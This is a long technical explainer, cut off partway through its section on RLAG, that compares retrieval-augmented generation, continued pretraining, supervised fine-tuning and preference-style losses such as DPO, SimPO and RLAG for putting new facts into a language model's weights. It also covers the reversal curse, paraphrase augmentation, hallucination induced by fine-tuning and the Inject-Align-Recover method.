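# Training retrieved documents into a language model's weights with preference-style losses, compared with retrieval and plain fine-tuning

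## Two places for new knowledge: the prompt and the weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most of the facts it can produce come from its training text, which stops at some date and may cover some specialised fields thinly. A developer can supply missing facts by placing documents in the model's prompt every time somebody asks a question, or by training the model further so that the facts end up in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions.

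One way to train facts into a model's weights uses a loss function from research on human preferences. Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) named their version Reinforcement Learning from Augmented Generation (RLAG) in *Embedding Domain Knowledge for Large Language Models*. For each question, RLAG takes retrieved documents and trains the model to rank its answer with those documents above its answer without them. It also makes the documents themselves more probable under the model. The older, simpler alternatives are leaving the documents in the prompt and plain fine-tuning.

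### Probabilities of tokens and texts

A language model takes in and produces *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a hypothetical model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

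Pretraining sets a language model's weights. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens and adjust the weights in many small steps, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model learns facts as a by-product. To reliably predict "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", it must store that fact somewhere in its weights. It also answers questions by predicting the next token. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin" after "Charles".

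A whole text has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, with $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the weights,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers work with the *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. Zero is certainty and more negative is less likely. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.4 and a log-probability of about −0.92.

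Nie and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "Which organization developed AlphaFold 3?" AlphaFold 3 is an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Google DeepMind announced it on 8 May 2024, in *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024), and credited itself and Isomorphic Labs as the developers. One of the three models in the RLAG experiments is Llama 3.1 8B. Its developer, Meta, gives it a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so its training text cannot have covered the announcement.

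The model still gives every possible answer some probability. Nie and colleagues offer five options: Google DeepMind, MIT Research, Stanford University, OpenAI and IBM. They attach each option to the question and compare the log-probabilities to find the model's choice. A model from 2023 may well choose Google DeepMind just because DeepMind built the earlier AlphaFold systems. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, raise this problem for multiple-choice tests in general. They count a model as having some knowledge of a set of questions if its accuracy beats chance (20 per cent for five options), but concede that a model with strong reasoning can get there partly by educated guessing.

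### Documents in the prompt

A prompt can supply the missing fact directly. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, prompting doesn't change the model's weights. It changes the context and the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes when making a prediction. With a news report about AlphaFold 3 in its prompt, the model will very probably answer "Google DeepMind" when asked who developed AlphaFold 3. A new conversation without the report starts from the same weights, so the model retains nothing from the report.

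*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means searching a document collection for each question and placing the passages found in the model's prompt. In the common method, which Ovadia and colleagues describe, a separate embedding model first turns every document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have vectors close together. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and picks the $K$ documents whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's vector. It then puts those documents before the question in the prompt.

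Nie and colleagues show three retrieved snippets for the AlphaFold question. One is about Google DeepMind researchers announcing the system, another is about OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the last is about the Nasdaq falling after DeepSeek's model arrived. Only the AlphaFold snippet helps, and the GPT-4o snippet contains the name of one of the wrong options. Retrieval often returns such a mixture, and the model has to pick out the relevant information.

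Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a trained retriever to a text generator and used an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, each 100 words long. They called the index non-parametric memory and the generator's weights parametric memory. They also distinguished *closed-book* systems, which answer without the relevant document, from *open-book* systems, which answer with it in the prompt. The same terms describe training without or with the document present. An open-book system still draws on its weights. For example, on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, their model correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

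### Documents in the weights

*Continued pretraining* (CPT) is further training on raw document text by predicting each next token. For a chunk of text $z$ that is $|z|$ tokens long, the loss is the average log-probability of its tokens with the sign reversed:

$$\ell_{\text{CPT}}(z)=-\frac{\log \pi_\theta(z)}{|z|}.$$

The training program adds this up over all the chunks in a batch.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains on example inputs with target outputs, here mostly question-answer pairs. Its loss has the same shape, except that the model predicts only the answer $y$ and has the question $x$ in front of it:

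$$\ell_{\text{SFT}}(x,y)=-\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}.$$

Both are negative log-likelihoods. The loss is zero if the model gives probability one to every correct token, and it grows as those tokens become less likely. Dividing by the length stops a long text from counting for more than a short one. (Nie and colleagues write both losses out token by token and omit the logarithm, almost certainly a slip.)

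CPT on the AlphaFold snippet trains the model to predict every word, and gives no more weight to the developer's name than to the word "announce". SFT would take the question as input and "Google DeepMind" as target. This focuses training on the relevant fact, but somebody has to write the question and answer first, and the rest of the document never enters the loss. Either kind of training can also cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities. Ovadia and colleagues recommend a much lower learning rate for CPT than for the original pretraining, so that each step changes the weights less.

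Developers do not have to update every weight. Hu and colleagues, in *LoRA* (2021), froze the pretrained weight matrices and trained only a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is a frozen matrix with $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, the fine-tuned model uses $W_0+BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $r$ is small. The number of trainable values falls from $n_{\text{out}}n_{\text{in}}$ to $r(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$. With $r=8$, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable values instead of 16.8 million. LoRA leaves the choice of loss open, so developers can combine it with CPT, SFT or a preference loss.

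### Training on pairs of answers

CPT and SFT each need a target text. Preference training needs a pair of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$. Researchers developed it to make models more helpful and better behaved, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The usual way to turn scores into preferences is the *Bradley-Terry* model. If the two answers have scores, or rewards, $r_w$ and $r_l$, then

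$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}=\sigma(r_w-r_l),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference matters.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to many such comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began from the known solution to the penalised problem, in which the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then renormalised, where $\beta$ is the strength of the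 penalty. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which makes it impractical to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in $r_w-r_l$. The resulting method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), minimises $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. The reward of an answer is $\beta$ times the gap between its log-probability under the model in training and its log-probability under the reference model. Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the step is larger for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

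DPO scores an answer relative to the reference model, but when a model generates text it uses only its own probabilities. The two can disagree. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, checked the training pairs after DPO and found that the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of them. Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model and uses that average as the score. It also subtracts a *margin* $\gamma$:

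$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $\beta$ merely scales the scores.

Dividing by length can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "OpenAI" is a single token with probability 0.4, while "Google DeepMind" is three tokens with probabilities 0.35, 0.95 and 0.99. The summed log-probabilities are −0.92 and −1.11, so the shorter answer scores higher. The averages are −0.92 and −0.37, so the longer answer does. Meng and colleagues chose the average because sums penalise long answers, and a model trained to overcome that penalty inflates the probability of long sequences. In their tests, removing the division by length led to longer and worse text. A drawback of the average is that tokens that follow almost automatically,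 such as "Mind" after "Deep", raise it.

The margin sets how far ahead the preferred answer must be before the loss becomes small. With $\gamma=1$, a lead of 1 still leaves a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 3 reduces it to 0.13. Meng and colleagues got good results with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5, and worse text when it was too large. SimPO scored up to 6.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but that benchmark compares answers to chat instructions, so the result is evidence about response quality and provides little evidence about learning new facts.

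Dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Without that anchor, the model has more freedom to drift. Meng and colleagues saw little drift in practice and attributed this to a small learning rate, training data from many domains, and the general robustness of large models. The condition about varied data seems unlikely to hold when every training question comes from one field, such as law or medicine.

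RLAG uses SimPO's length-normalised score and margin, and like SimPO it needs no reference model. Its preferences come from the model's own answers rather than from human judgements. The answer the model picks with the snippets in its prompt is preferred over the answer it picks from the question alone. This is an unusual use of a preference loss, since Ovadia and colleagues note that such methods improve the overall quality and behaviour of a model's responses but do not necessarily widen its knowledge. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If the model first chose "OpenAI" for the AlphaFold question, training could satisfy the ranking by making "OpenAI" very unlikely, without making "Google DeepMind" any more likely in a closed-book test.

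### What the training should achieve

Ovadia and colleagues define *knowledge injection* by its result. Given a model, a set of factual questions and a body of text relevant to them, the aim is any transformation that uses the text to raise the model's accuracy on the questions. RAG and fine-tuning both qualify. Nie and colleagues set a more specific goal for the weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before training, $\theta_1$ the weights after it, and $Z_x$ the documents retrieved for question $x$. They want

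$$\pi_{\theta_1}(\cdot\mid x)\;\approx\;\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,Z_x)\;\succ\;\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x),$$

where the dot stands for the whole distribution over answers and $\succ$ means "is preferable to". After training, the model should answer the bare question as it used to answer with the documents in front of it.

This makes the open-book model the teacher, so the trained model also learns its mistakes. If the search had returned only the snippets about GPT-4o and the Nasdaq, the target distribution might well favour OpenAI. The formula also covers only one question at a time. A model could match the target for "Which organization developed AlphaFold 3?" and still fail on "What did Google DeepMind announce in May 2024?", although the same snippet helps with both. Nie and colleagues say they want the model to assimilate the knowledge in the documents, not just reproduce answers.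 Testing whether it does requires new questions.

The main reason to train retrieved documents into the weights is that retrieval adds storage and slows every answer. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) argues for distilling retrieved information into parameters so that a model can reuse it without searching again. This also shortens prompts. In their astronomy and current-events tasks, Nie and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 tokens of retrieved text per query, many times the length of a question like the one about AlphaFold. RLAG still needs relevant documents for every training question, so it doesn't eliminate search. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which rules out closed models that don't expose them, whereas RAG works with any model that accepts a prompt.

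Storing knowledge in the weights gives developers less control over what the system contains. In 2020, Lewis and colleagues noted that developers cannot easily expand or revise purely parametric memory, and that it offers little insight into why the model answered as it did. With an index, a user can read the passage behind an answer, and an editor can replace it. For example, the AlphaFold snippet credits Google DeepMind and leaves out Isomorphic Labs. In a RAG system, an editor can add the missing name to the document, and the next answer can include it. If the omission is in the weights, the developer has to train the model again and then check that its other answers have not gotten worse.

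## Plain fine-tuning on documents or on questions about them

CPT and SFT are the obvious ways to put documents into a model's weights, so RLAG has to beat both to justify its added complexity. Both store facts, but a model often cannot produce a stored fact unless the question resembles the training text. Much of the recent progress has come from rewriting that text while keeping the ordinary loss. "Plain fine-tuning" can therefore mean anything from a few passes over raw articles to training on thousands of generated rewrites, and the meaning of RLAG's lead over its CPT and SFT baselines depends on which version they use.

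### What each loss teaches

CPT covers every sentence of a document, including facts that nobody thought to ask about, but it doesn't train the model to answer questions. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a knowledge cutoff of November 2023, on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. To answer one test question, a model had to give the heat index in the Philippine town of Iba on 28 April 2024, a single number in an article of 30,000 characters. After 40 passes over the articles, the models answered 11 per cent of such questions correctly.

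To find out why, Zhao and colleagues ran nearly 4,000 further fine-tuning experiments on Gemini 1.5 models, varying the number and kind of facts, the format of the training data and the type of test. Question-answer pairs were among the best formats and Wikipedia-style articles among the worst. Results differed little between facts about real things, invented things and the model's own persona. Numbers were harder to teach than categories. The models were also poor at using a newly trained fact as one step in a chain of reasoning, even when they could state it on request.

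SFT does train the model to answer questions, but only about the facts that its training questions cover, and another language model usually writes those questions. In *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) repeatedly prompted a large model to cover two IBM technical books, but the training pairs still covered only 84.4 and 82.5 per cent of the books' tokens. Coverage was 49 per cent on a set of Wikipedia documents. The researchers then split the generated pairs at random into training and test sets, which is common practice. Such a test barely measures whether the model learned the facts that the question writer skipped, because those facts are mostly missing from the test too.

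A fine-tuned model can answer its training questions correctly and still fail on variations of them. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early benchmark, used the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google to teach five models recent news and facts about invented people. After up to 30 passes over the training data, the three OpenAI models reproduced between 91 and 100 per cent of the training answers. When the questions were reworded, GPT-4o mini still answered 98 per cent of the news questions and 89 per cent of those about people correctly, while the larger GPT-4o answered 56 and 19 per cent. One model had learned that the first-pitch temperature at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit, and it gave the same answer when the question named a date in 2030. Two of the three OpenAI models were worse after training than before at identifying which of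 two invented people was heavier.

In FineTuneBench's best-known results, models averaged 37 per cent on rephrased or applied questions about new facts and 19 per cent on those about updates to facts they already had, such as a renamed code function. Those averages include two Gemini models that hardly learned the training answers, and without them the figures are about 60 and 25 per cent. The Gemini failure probably came from the fine-tuning service's default settings, because Zhao and colleagues later taught Gemini 1.5 models facts through question-answer pairs. All five models are now old and the figures are out of date, but newer work still finds a gap between reciting an answer and using the fact.

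### One wording and one direction

Suppose that a developer trains a model on the sentence "Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3." The log-probability that CPT raises is a sum of three parts:

$$\log\pi_\theta(\text{Google DeepMind})+\log\pi_\theta(\text{announced}\mid\text{Google DeepMind})+\log\pi_\theta(\text{AlphaFold 3}\mid\text{Google DeepMind announced}).$$

Answering "Which organization developed AlphaFold 3?" requires the probability of "Google DeepMind" given "AlphaFold 3". None of the three parts contains it, because the sentence trains the model in the opposite direction, to predict the system from the company.

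In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that language models do not bridge this gap on their own. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts put the name first and 30 put the description first, and each had 30 paraphrases. When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description half the time. That score was lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When the model was tested in the opposite order from training, its accuracy was at most 0.1 per cent, and the log-probability of the correct name was no higher than that of a random one. The paraphrases did not help, because they all kept the original order. Neither did recasting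 the facts as questions and answers, or adding other facts that appeared in both orders.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

Theoretical work suggests that the training signal causes the failure on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that stores its facts in one matrix. It proves that training on forward facts fills the block of the matrix used for forward questions but leaves the block for reversed questions at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores the same as the wrong ones. *A Theoretical Analysis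 of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also traces the problem to next-token prediction, which uses only the text before each token. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) rules out the other natural explanation, that models do not understand inverse relations. In its controlled experiments on artificial sets of linked facts, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical once the training data contained both orders.

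A developer can also change the training format, for example by showing the model a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence, and computing the loss only on the full sentence. If the blank hides the name, the model has to predict the name after seeing the description. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. With this training, the model got 45 per cent of reversed celebrity questions right, against nearly zero with ordinary next-token training. When the blanks never covered the name, accuracy fell back to zero. In the model's internal representations, a reversed fact was about as far from its forward version as an unrelated fact was. The model seems to have stored the reversed fact as a second fact rather than learned a more flexible version of the first.

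The reversal failure occurs when the facts are stored in the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning gave near-zero accuracy on reversals because the model always chose names it had seen as targets in training. With the entire training set in the prompt, accuracy was close to perfect. They then had a model with the documents in its prompt write rephrasings, reversals and inferences, and fine-tuned on these along with the original documents. This raised closed-book accuracy on reversals to a similar level.

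On a richer dataset, an invented hierarchy of animals and objects with nonsense names, plain fine-tuning did score above chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could use related facts to find the answer. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can link eagles to birds by association. Augmented fine-tuning still did much better. Questions about categories with only one fact in the training data remained hard for every method, including placing the documents in the prompt.

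### Rewriting the training text

When a model can recite facts only in one form, the most common remedy is to train it on paraphrases. In the best-known example, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies. Paraphrasing the biographies raised recall of the facts from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent, according to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing questions about some of the facts into pretraining helped the model recall other facts, while adding the questions later, during instruction tuning, did not. Running CPT first and then using SFT to draw the knowledge out may therefore not work.

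Lee and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on harder material than the simple facts in biographies: 36 computer science papers, US appellate court opinions and medical case reports, all published after the models' cutoff. They compared paraphrases with "auxiliary views", which are rewrites as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer thread. An auxiliary view explains the same material from another angle, whereas a paraphrase mostly swaps words. Every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents, so a condition with auxiliary views repeated the original less often.

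In their most realistic test, they resumed the original pretraining run of the 7-billion-parameter model and added the documents to 100 successive training batches. The table gives the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The factual questions come from single sentences in the documents, and the inference questions require combining facts.

| Training text | Factual (%) | Inference (%) |
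|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Training on the auxiliary views alone beat training on the documents, even on facts the documents state outright. It did worse on fill-in-the-blank items that stay close to the original sentences, so the original documents still help when exact wording matters. The gains were modest, and after a hundred exposures the best model still got more than half of the factual questions wrong.

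Lee and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrasing. With small batches, a model that sees the same document repeatedly improves for about 20 exposures and then overfits, and paraphrases delay the overfitting. With large batches, the unrelated text in each batch prevents overfitting, so paraphrases add little. Paraphrasing and auxiliary views both did little or nothing for a model with 1 billion parameters. Across eleven model configurations used to write the auxiliary views, the strength of the writing model had no visible effect on what the trained model learned, but the amount of text did.

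Training data can include varied answers as well as varied documents. Bhushan and colleagues argue that a model trained on one fixed answer per question partly learns the style of that answer. They had a large model write an average of 4.6 answers to each question and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on all of them. They measured token-level recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the model's answer. At test time the model also had five retrieved passages in its prompt, so the results reflect both what it learned in training and what it read in the prompt.

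Their full method reached a recall of 77.6 on one book, against 70.6 for RAFT, an earlier method that fine-tunes with relevant passages in some prompts and only irrelevant ones in others. This relative gain of 10 per cent is the largest they report. On the other book, their method reached 76.4 and RAFT 70.9. Without the extra answers, their method's recall on the first book fell to 72.0.

Less varied wording may not explain all of that drop. The extra answers also raised the share of the books' tokens covered by the training data to over 92 per cent, so the model saw more facts. They also made the model practise the same question with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. When Bhushan and colleagues removed this practice but kept the extra answers, recall was 76.2, which suggests that the practice accounts for about a quarter of the gain from the extra answers. The experiment does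 not separate the effects of wording and coverage.

Because these effects are large, weak baselines are a serious problem when evaluating more elaborate methods. *SPA* (2026) offers a simple, scalable baseline and reports that it outperformed earlier knowledge-injection methods in those methods' own experimental settings, on reading comprehension (SQuAD), long documents (QuALITY) and questions that combine several documents (MultiHop-RAG).

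### New facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at facts it already knew. This literature often uses *hallucination* to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. To measure the effect, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, wrote questions about Wikipedia facts and asked the model each one 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it never was. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

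The model first learned the question format, and its accuracy on held-out known facts reached 93 per cent. As it then memorised the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. With training only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. The result reproduces a 2024 finding by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, and the pattern also held for larger Qwen and Llama models.

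To find the mechanism, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that made-up places lie in certain countries. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the city-like names cost up to 39 points of accuracy on real places, and the codes at most 4. The number of new facts did little harm by itself. Their explanation treats the model's memory as a set of links between a vector $k$ for each subject and a vector $u$ for each answer. One training step on a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

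$$\Delta s_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects look to the model. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece too, because it represents the two names similarly. A random code overlaps with nothing, so its fact stays put.

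This matters for domain documents, which are full of new things with names like those of old ones. Training on the release date of AlphaFold 3 could plausibly make a model misdate AlphaFold 2. Limiting how far the weights move is not enough. LoRA, weight decay and penalties on changes to the weights all left accuracy on held-out facts between 78 and 84 per cent. A penalty on changes in the model's output worked much better. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one pass on known facts only, froze a copy as a teacher, and continued with

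$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\bigr),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the teacher's. Held-out accuracy then fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Updating only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model then learned about 1 per cent of the new ones, which defeats the purpose of knowledge injection.

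*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes KnownPatch, which needs fewer resources and adds a small number of known facts late in training. It may work because of its timing, since half of the facts in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment were already known and were mixed in throughout training, but the forgetting still happened.

### Inject, Align, Recover

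In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) combine these ideas into a three-stage method, IAR, that needs no new loss. The first stage trains the model on text that covers the documents densely, the second trains it to answer questions, and the third repairs some of the damage to its other abilities.

*Inject* turns each document into training examples with an instruction and a target. In continuation, the model gets the beginning of a document and must produce the rest. In rewriting, it gets a summary, an outline or a list of key facts and must produce the full document. In reconstruction, it gets only a short, generic reading instruction and must produce the full document, which is close to CPT with a prompt in front. The loss is the SFT loss from the previous section, computed only on the target.

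*Align* is ordinary SFT on question-answer pairs about the documents, starting from the injected model. *Recover* then merges the result with the original model. If $\theta_0$ is the original model's weights and $\theta_{\text{IA}}$ the weights after the first two stages, the simplest merge is

$$\theta_R=\theta_0+\lambda\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\theta_{\text{IA}}-\theta_0.$$

The merged model is the original at $\lambda=0$ and the fully trained one at $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=0.7$, each weight keeps 70 per cent of its change. Kou and colleagues also tried three related operators. SLERP moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. TIES keeps only the largest changes, for example the top 30 per cent, and DARE drops a random share of the changes and scales up the rest. They tested twelve merges for each trained model and chose one on validation data, putting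 accuracy on the documents first and requiring better general scores than SFT. They chose TIES with the top 30 per cent in five of the eight main settings and $\lambda=0.7$ in the other three.

Kou and colleagues ran four small models on two document collections, Common Corpus (14,258 training and 750 test questions) and the Chinese collection CCI (10,926 and 575). Language models wrote the questions and reference answers from the documents, and the tested models saw only the questions. A panel of language models judged the answers and counted partly correct ones as correct. Kou and colleagues measured general ability by averaging scores on IFEval (instruction following), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) and MSBench (chat responses).

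Compared with three passes of SFT, IAR scored higher on document accuracy and all three general benchmarks in seven of the eight settings. The average gains were 3.6 points in document accuracy and 12.1 points in general ability. Because IAR trains on far more text, Kou and colleagues also ran a control on two of the models, in which SFT repeated its questions for 11 to 21 passes to use about as many tokens. Each cell below gives document accuracy, then the mean of the three general benchmarks.

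| Collection and model | Original model | SFT, 3 passes | SFT, same tokens as IAR | IAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 60.8 | 35.5 / 29.0 | 40.4 / 30.9 | 36.5 / 41.9 |
| Common Corpus, Qwen3 4B | 34.3 / 75.9 | 42.4 / 37.0 | 46.8 / 42.1 | 50.5 / 47.4 |
| CCI, Llama 3.2 3B | 29.2 / 60.8 | 53.0 / 38.4 | 53.0 / 30.6 | 55.3 / 43.7 |
| CCI, Qwen3 4B | 70.6 / 75.9 | 75.1 / 40.5 | 72.2 / 46.0 | 76.3 / 70.2 |

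Part of IAR's advantage on Common Corpus comes from extra passes over the same questions. For Llama, longer SFT scored 3.9 points higher than IAR on document accuracy there, but IAR preserved much more general ability. On CCI, extra passes did not improve document accuracy, and IAR did better on every measure.

Plain SFT on Common Corpus lowered Qwen3 4B's MMLU score from 65.8 to 8.8 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Forgetting facts would not by itself push a model below chance. The test allowed ten tokens for a single-letter answer, but SFT had just trained the model to answer in paragraphs, so much of the fall probably comes from the model no longer answering in the required format. IAR brought the score back only to 19.5 per cent.

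The improvement in general ability seems to come from merging. Kou and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Before merging, the injected and aligned models averaged 39.2, 45.3 and 53.5 on the general benchmarks, against 41.0, 58.1 and 53.0 for SFT, so they were no better overall. Merging then raised their averages by 15 to 24 points and lowered document accuracy by about one point. The published comparisons do not include SFT followed by the same merge, which would show how much of the 12.1-point gain is possible without the Inject stage. The evidence for Inject itself is that document accuracy before merging was 0.4 to 7.7 points higher than SFT's in all eight main settings.

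IAR did worse in several other comparisons. For Phi-4-mini on CCI, SFT had slightly higher document accuracy (40.2 against 39.7) and a higher MMLU score. For Llama on Common Corpus, SFT on synthetic question-answer data made separately for each model reached 39.9 per cent, against IAR's 36.5. LoRA often kept more general ability but learned much less from the documents, as did FAPM, which reverts all but a tenth of the weight changes. For Qwen3 4B on Common Corpus, applying FAPM to the injected and aligned model gave 44.1 per cent on the documents and a general average of 77.7, slightly above the original model's. The IAR model scored 50.5 per cent on the documents but had a general average of 47.4, so many developers would choose the FAPM model.

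Raw CPT followed by SFT was also competitive when it started from the same instruction-tuned model as IAR. Kou and colleagues compared them in three settings. For Llama on Common Corpus, raw CPT followed by SFT reached 38.7 per cent on the documents, against 38.3 for the best injected and aligned model before merging. It was about a point behind for Phi on Common Corpus and almost six points behind for Llama on CCI. Only the last setting therefore gives much support for using elaborate reconstruction tasks instead of raw text.

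Every result comes from a single training run. With 575 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 per cent is about 2 points. In three of the eight settings, IAR's gain over SFT in document accuracy was only 1 or 2 points, which could easily be noise. The larger gains, such as the 9.7 points for Phi and 8.1 for Qwen3 4B on Common Corpus, are less likely to be noise.

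## Ranking the answer given with documents above the answer given without them

RLAG, which Nie and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, trains a model by comparing the options it picks for multiple-choice questions with and without documents in its prompt. Training requires a collection of documents and a set of questions, but not the correct answers. It also doesn't require adding paraphrases, question-answer pairs, reconstruction tasks or other training text, as the strongest plain fine-tuning results do.

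### One training round

For each question $x$, a round of RLAG runs as follows.

1. A search returns a set of passages $Z_x$. Nie and colleagues used the top three for medical exam questions and the top five for astronomy and current events. For bar exam questions, the dataset itself supplies the relevant passages.
2. The training program attaches each answer option to the question and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. It does this once with the passages in front and once without, so a question with five options gets ten scores.
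3. The option with the highest score when the passages are present becomes the augmented answer $y_w$. The option with the highest score when they are absent becomes the naive answer $y_l$.
4. The program computes the loss from $y_w$, $y_l$ and the passages, and updates the weights.
5. The updated model scores the next batch of questions. When the same question comes round again, the program picks both answers afresh.

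The model ranks a fixed list of options without any randomness and writes no text of its own, although Nie and colleagues call the scoring and picking "sampling". The method as published therefore needs questions that come with options. The appendix gives a prompt template that lists all the options, asks for the exact text of one of them and has a line for the related literature, which stays empty in the closed-book case. The main text instead describes joining each option directly to the question, to avoid any bias from a template. The two descriptions are not quite consistent, and the difference could matter, because a model that has just read "Google DeepMind" in a list of options can very easily predict the later tokens of that name.

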